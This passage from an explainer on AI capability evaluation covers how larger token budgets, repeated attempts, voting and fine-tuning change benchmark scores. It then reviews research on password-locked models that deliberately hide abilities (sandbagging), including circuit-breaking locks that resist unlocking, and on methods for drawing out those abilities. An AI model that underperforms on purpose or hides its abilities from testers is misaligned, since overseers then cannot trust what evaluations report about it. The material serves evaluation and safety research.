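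The tasks were artificial and most of the runs used one model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Still, the contrast with METR's experiment makes sense, because METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving well before their budget ran out, while Opus stopped working when it could still improve.

### Larger budgets

A model can also fail because the tester's budget is too small. Joel Becker (2026) argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* that this is common. He defines adequate labour as letting a model use tokens until it stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

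His examples suggest that many comparisons with people are uneven. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning papers, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best model but had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, running a model costs a few dollars at most, while paying a person to do the same work would cost hundreds.

Some models don't use all the time they have. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a small model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stop after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tend to score higher, but this may be partly because an agent that is making progress has more reason to continue. Becker gives examples rather than a new experiment, and a reader replied that repeating a task and keeping the best attempt should bring logarithmic returns at best, so each further gain would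 take more attempts than the last.

#### Hacking tasks

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

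The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled:

$$s(B)\approx a+b\log_2 B$$

Here *B* is the number of tokens, *a* is a constant and *b* is the gain per doubling. To illustrate the risk for safety decisions, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

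The tests were still affordable, since a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each. To choose a limit, AISI and Irregular suggest dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the limit is too low for the model to finish, falls as a higher limit lets more attempts succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success yields the most successes for the money, but a determined attacker might be willing to pay more.

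#### Longer tasks run out first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person needs. On hacking and software tasks, token use grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine how high a model's time horizon can go.

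AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For leading models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The trend among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so progress looked faster.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from tasks that take a person at most 12 hours. AISI had also already found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the lack of longer tasks was the main limit on their measured horizons. The 2-hour figure probably describes the fitted trend and not those two models.

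#### Five other benchmarks

To find out whether hacking is a special case, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets on five other benchmarks. They compacted long histories and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the score at the largest budget testers typically use. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

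| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
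| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained few points, but its budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was almost as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit, so there may be more headroom than the small gain implies. HealthBench is a null result for this method, because a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

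The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

A larger budget helped newer models mainly by letting them solve harder tasks and solve the tasks within their reach more consistently, while token savings were less regular. A low limit can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

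#### How repeated submissions count

These curves credit a model if any of its submissions is correct, even if it later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring only the first or last submission from runs in which the models received no feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, but did not change on SWE-Bench Pro.

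Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model submit more answers raised its score there by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. In real use, a model can often get similar feedback on a programming problem by running tests, but it usually has no such check on an expert-knowledge question. The 25.2-point gain therefore measures what the model can do when it is reliably told whether its answers are right.

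### Many attempts at the same question

Instead of extending one attempt, a tester can start many separate ones. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

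This calculation requires the success rate on each question, not the average over a benchmark. A model that always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but it still solves only 5% when given 50 attempts. Two models with the same average score can therefore have very different pass@50 scores.

The 92% is usable only if someone can recognise the right answer. Suppose a checker examines the 50 answers one at a time and returns the first one it accepts. It accepts every right answer but may also accept wrong ones.

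| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% |
| All | 5% |

A checker that wrongly accepts one answer in ten loses most of the gain. The check is almost perfect for a hacking task with a secret code to find, or a proof that software can verify. For medical advice, it may be little better than the model's own judgement. An attacker who needs only one success can also test each attempt in the real world, provided that failed attempts use few resources and don't reveal the attack.

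#### One long attempt or ten short ones

Ten full-length attempts use ten times the budget of one, so part of the gain in pass@10 comes from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues removed this advantage by splitting the same total budget among the attempts.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Any of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
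| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget into short attempts worked much better on the two benchmarks where the models only answer questions. On the other three, an agent has to build up work over many steps, and each attempt needs a large share of the budget to make progress. The newest models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt.

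The large gain on HealthBench needs careful interpretation. The benchmark's graders award partial credit, and the researchers counted any score above 0.38, the median, as a pass. Because answers vary randomly, the best of ten will pass more often than a single answer, even if no doctor could tell which of the ten was best. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks.

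#### Majority voting

When nobody can check a model's answers, the tester can sample several and take the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) did this with PaLM on GSM8K, sampling many chains of reasoning for each question. This raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting works because correct reasoning leads to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. When the wrong answers are spread out, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 samples and 85% with 25. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with 5 samples and 15% with 25.

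With enough samples, voting returns whatever answer the model gives most often. It can't recover the rare success that pass@50 counts. The gain is usable without a checker, however, so it is better evidence of what an ordinary user could get. Voting also needs answers that software can match, which makes it awkward for essays and programs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to state which method they used to combine attempts, because each one measures something different. (Averaging numeric ratings, covered earlier, is a separate method.)

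### Changing the model's training

Light fine-tuning can fix habits that a prompt can't, such as refusing to answer or handing part of a task back to the user. METR's guidelines call for at least basic training in following instructions and using tools before testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Training can hide ability as well. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tested models part of the way between their state before instruction tuning and their final state. If the weights before tuning are *θ*<sub>0</sub> and the weights afterwards are *θ*<sub>1</sub>, the mixed model has weights

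$$\theta_\lambda=\theta_0+\lambda(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

where *λ* sets the strength of the tuning from 0 to 1. In several families of models, a value below 1 improved results on classic language tasks with solved examples in the prompt, but the models then followed instructions less well. No single setting was best for both, so a tester who wants to know the limits of a model may need more than one version of it. This requires the weights from before and after tuning, which outside testers of closed models rarely have.

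A higher score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out one it already had. The model probably had the skill already if a few examples produce good performance on a wide range of tasks, and probably learned it in training if the gain takes thousands of examples and appears only on similar tasks. Both kinds of gain matter when assessing what a thief could do with stolen weights, but only the first counts when assessing what the original model could do.

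### How to avoid tuning on the test questions

Searching for a better prompt can produce a higher score by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 questions and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would average about 69%. In practice the prompts mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

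AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's checklist for preventing such mistakes. Before the main experiment, researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They don't tune on test data. They also fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the standard prompting methods before concluding that it lacks an ability. They report failed methods as well as successful ones, so that others don't repeat the work or see only the attempts that happened to succeed.

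The International Network recommends a three-way split of the questions and refers to AISI's protocol for the details:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which the testers read closely to see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts, settings and tools.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they don't look at until they have fixed every choice.

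The sets share no items, and only the evaluation set counts towards the reported score. In the example with 20 prompts, the winning prompt would then average 60% on the new questions, as it should.

The split makes the score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the evaluation set has 25, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to detect most of the gains in this section. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the network notes that the number of items matters more than the share. A tester with thousands of questions can tune on a small fraction and evaluate on the rest, but for a set as small as the 12 FrontierMath problems, it makes more sense to choose the method on a different benchmark.

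Testers also have to run the baseline on the same evaluation set, since those questions may happen to be easier than the others. They should put similar effort into each model they compare. METR mostly tuned its agents for GPT-4 and reused those methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

METR's guidelines are less strict about the final test and let testers fix spurious failures that first appear there. To keep testers from using these fixes to get a convenient score, the guidelines have them explain every failed run, and an outside reviewer can check the explanations against the transcripts. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final ones suggests that the tuning fitted the practice tasks too closely. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, where the testers know in advance what ability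 they should find.

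## Elicitation tested on models with a known hidden ability

A few good demonstrations usually restore most of an ability that researchers have hidden in a model. In one study, a single demonstration was enough for models with 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already gets some answers right, and prompting gives uneven results. The same training can raise the scores of models with no hidden ability, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the ability was already there.

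### Why testers need a known ceiling

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ceiling, so its scores can't show how much headroom an elicitation method has missed. Researchers get around this by building models with an ability they can switch on. A *password-locked model* performs well when the prompt contains a set string and badly when it doesn't. The tester tries to restore the good performance without using the password and calculates

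$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{score with the password}-\text{locked score}}$$

If a model scores 30% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the gap.

The model's score with the password is a lower bound on its ability. Better prompts or extra training might raise the score, so recovery can exceed 100%.

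### How few demonstrations unlock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt began and ended with a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. Most of the training prompts without the correct password contained a wrong one, so that the model would learn to give strong answers only with the correct password.

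The researchers did this for programming, competition maths, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU. They then fine-tuned each locked model on demonstrations without the password and tested it on new problems.

On the three tasks with long written answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU, where the answer is a letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more to learn from than a letter does, and is harder to memorise.

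The quality of the demonstrations limited the result more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities could have had the same problem, because the demonstrations came from an earlier Claude and may have been worse than what the new model could do.

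Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem often restored performance on other kinds. In maths, training on one area restored performance in the rest, even when each area had its own password. The transfer was less consistent on MMLU.

#### When reinforcement learning fails

Sometimes a tester can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Reinforcement learning suits this case because the model generates its own answers and learns from the ones that score well. In the simplest version they tried, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times.

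This training recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations. It did worse on maths when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, because that model is very bad at maths and the training had few right answers to reinforce.

The method breaks down quickly as the locked model's starting success rate falls. If the model gets 10% of problems right, 640 attempts contain about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training set. At 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that all 640 are wrong. Otherwise, there is usually only one right answer, and the training set contains it along with 63 wrong ones. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations first often helped, presumably because it raised the starting success rate.

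### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on locked models. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on programming. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning. They also built models that were harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, a stage of training that disrupts the model's internal state when the password is missing.

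Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and leaves its weights alone. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the activations. Le and colleagues argue that it failed because it was the wrong kind of edit. They find the direction *v* along which the activations differ most clearly between the locked and unlocked states, and set the activation's position along that direction to its unlocked value *t*\*:

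$$h\mapsto h-(h^\top v)\,v+t^*v$$

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, short of that threshold.

The table gives recovery on multiple-choice science questions for five of the eleven models tested.

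| Model | Set to the unlocked value | Set to zero | Fine-tuning | Random noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% | 102% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% | 100% | 0% |

The method also recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third.

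Steering has an unfair advantage in this comparison because Le and colleagues found the unlocked value by recording the model's activations with the password in the prompt. Two to five recordings were enough, but a tester facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have any. In one small model, recovery fell to about 28% when the researchers estimated the direction without the password.

#### Fine-tuning does not always win

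*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports much worse results for fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy for two password-locked versions of Mistral, a base model and one tuned to follow instructions, each with and without circuit-breaking.

| Method | Base, locked | Instruct, locked | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, circuit-broken |
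|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the two models with only a password lock, five examples in the prompt beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. With circuit-breaking, the best method differed between the models. Scores from full fine-tuning of the locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials, so a single run could have landed far from the average.

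It's hard to say why fine-tuning did so well in one study and so badly in the other. The locks differ, and the amount of data and the training settings probably matter too. Prompting is especially sensitive to how a lock was made. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they didn't specifically try to make the locks resist it. A tester should try several methods and keep the best score.

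#### A misleading readout

Le and colleagues tested steering on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they read only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they required coherent answers, so a tester who checked only the letters would have overestimated how much of the ability was restored.

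The ability was even harder to elicit from the paper's own circuit-broken models. Steering made the score slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. But the models scored almost as well as the original when the prompt contained the password, so they still had the ability even though none of the methods tried had restored the score.

### Larger models, and models that hide nothing

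*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. A second team had to work out which were locked. The study therefore applied the same elicitation methods to locked and unlocked models.

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single transcript of Claude solving a problem. This fully restored the locked models' performance on their locked tasks. But some models without a lock also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, the reference model, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems.

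Tic-tac-toe was an extreme case. Most models rose to nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by copying the moves from that game.

The demonstration raised one locked model's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. The lock can't account for the other 22 or so. The demonstration may have taught the model something about the tasks, or the password may not have brought out everything the model could do. Taylor and colleagues also kept whichever training checkpoint scored best on the evaluation itself, so every gain is partly luck.

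Prompting was less useful. The team tried solved examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, but many of them raised the scores of models without a lock as much as those of locked models. Even with the training results, the team misclassified three of the five models. A large gain is evidence that a model can do better than its first score, but weak evidence about why that score was low.

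### Soft prompts as a measure of distance

A tester may also want to know how much effort it takes to bring out an ability. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes measuring this with *soft prompts*. In an ordinary prompt, the model converts each token from a fixed vocabulary into a list of numbers. In a soft prompt, training finds the best numbers directly, without going through the vocabulary, while the model's weights stay fixed. A soft prompt can therefore express instructions that no text could.

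The distance to an ability is the smallest number of soft tokens *n* that brings the loss *L* below a chosen threshold *T*:

$$C=\min\{n: L(n)\le T\}$$

If there is no natural threshold, the tester can look for the point where further tokens stop helping. Nordby mostly uses this measure. The table shows losses (lower is better) for a model with 160 million parameters.

| Soft tokens | Repeating one token | Predicting chess moves |
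|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 256 | – | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | – | 0.91 |

Four soft tokens are enough to elicit repetition, so it is very close to the model's default behavior. Chess is much further from that default, and soft prompts may be unable to elicit it. Even with the longest prompts, the model struggled to produce legal moves, so much of the drop in loss probably came from learning how moves are written.

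A long soft prompt has many trainable parameters, so one that needs hundreds of tokens to work may be teaching the model as well as instructing it. The measurements are also rough, because Nordby lacked the computing power to finish most of the training. In some cases, 64 tokens did worse than 16.

Nordby argues that a model's workings can't be hidden from this kind of training, because the same kind of training produced the model, but he didn't test any password-locked models. Le and colleagues trained a soft prompt on a circuit-broken model and recovered at most 2% of the gap, although the ability was still there. So a failed search doesn't show that an ability is absent, though a short distance is good evidence that it is easy to reach.

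### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can teach a model an ability as well as reveal one it already had. With a password-locked model, researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability existed before fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish whether fine-tuning recovered that ability or built a new one. Ordinary models have no password, so researchers can't run even this check on them.

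The 512 MMLU labels used for training carry at most 1,024 bits of information, since each label picks one of four options and so carries at most two bits. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the model on about 3,100 other questions, covering subjects from anatomy to law. The labels can't contain the facts needed to answer those questions, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. This argument is weaker for a skill such as using a tool, where one example may teach a method that works on every problem.

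#### Counting the bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss on the correct answer. The excess description length adds up how much worse those losses are than the fully trained model's average loss on new examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

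Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. The first reaches 0.2 bits after one example, so it has absorbed 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 500 examples and absorbs about 450 bits. The two models score the same before training and the same after it, but the first almost certainly had the ability already.

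*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to the same level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

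Neither count gives a clean dividing line. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock MMLU, even though the model already had the ability. A quick gain can also come from learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as a separate early effect. A model that learns from one example to write "The answer is" may gain many points without getting any better at arithmetic, because the grader now recognizes answers that a better grader would have accepted before.

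#### The control

The most direct check is to give the same training to a model that never had the ability. Suppose a locked model's score rises from 30% to 65%, and a similar model without the ability rises from 30% to 40%. About 10 points of the locked model's gain could come from teaching or from learning the format. The other 25 points are better evidence of a hidden ability.

A good control model is hard to find. It should have the same size and general skill as the locked model but lack this one ability, which may mean training a model from scratch without the relevant data. The studies mostly use substitutes:

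| Study | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | The same locked models, trained on a weak model's answers |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same training on models without a lock |
| Le and colleagues | Steering along a random direction |
| *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* | The same training on smaller models |
| *Bits That Count* | Experiments that control what the model already knows |

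The last row comes closest to the ideal, and *Bits That Count* reports that prior knowledge causes the difference between the two learning patterns. Taylor and colleagues' comparison addresses a different question, because an ordinary model without a lock may still have an ability it doesn't show. The 10-point gain in that comparison could therefore come from teaching the model something new or from drawing out an ability it already had.

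The weak answers used by Greenblatt and colleagues serve as a control, because training on them teaches the format and little else. This training still raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, which suggests that training of any kind removes part of the lock. The gain was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations.

Steering provides separate evidence that elicitation doesn't teach the models the answers. Le and colleagues' edit writes the same few numbers into the model for every question, so it can't supply any answers. It still restored nearly all of the locked models' accuracy on new questions, while edits in random directions recovered about 0%. The locked models must therefore have had the knowledge already.

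In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. The same training barely helped models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, or made them worse. This suggests that the large model already had most of the ability. But large models may also learn more from each example, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

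### Whether locked abilities resemble missed ones

In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues used the format as the password. They trained a model to solve maths problems well in English with standard mathematical notation, and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. Training on a few good examples in the weak format restored its performance there. This experiment most closely matches the format effects described earlier, and it suggests that light training can carry an ability from one format to another.

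Most password-locked models differ from models that fail in ordinary ways, because researchers train them to do the task well when given the password. This makes the ability unusually easy to bring out. An ability that a model picked up incidentally may take far more examples to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore say that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures than about deliberate underperformance.

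Small models trained from scratch with the lock in place took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that had it added later by fine-tuning. The task was artificial and the models had only 18 million parameters, but the result suggests that locks added by fine-tuning make elicitation look easier than it is.

Different causes of a low score also seem to work differently inside the model. Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt with models that had been trained with a lock. The internal direction that restored performance in one kind of model recovered about 0% of the gap in the other. If two deliberate causes differ this much, a method that restores a password-locked model's performance may not help a model that misreads an awkward prompt.

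Locked models are useful for testing elicitation methods that change what the model writes. Truncated answers and parse failures don't need this kind of elicitation. A procedure that misses most of a locked ability will probably miss naturally hidden ones too, but one that recovers all of it may still leave an ordinary model performing well below its best.
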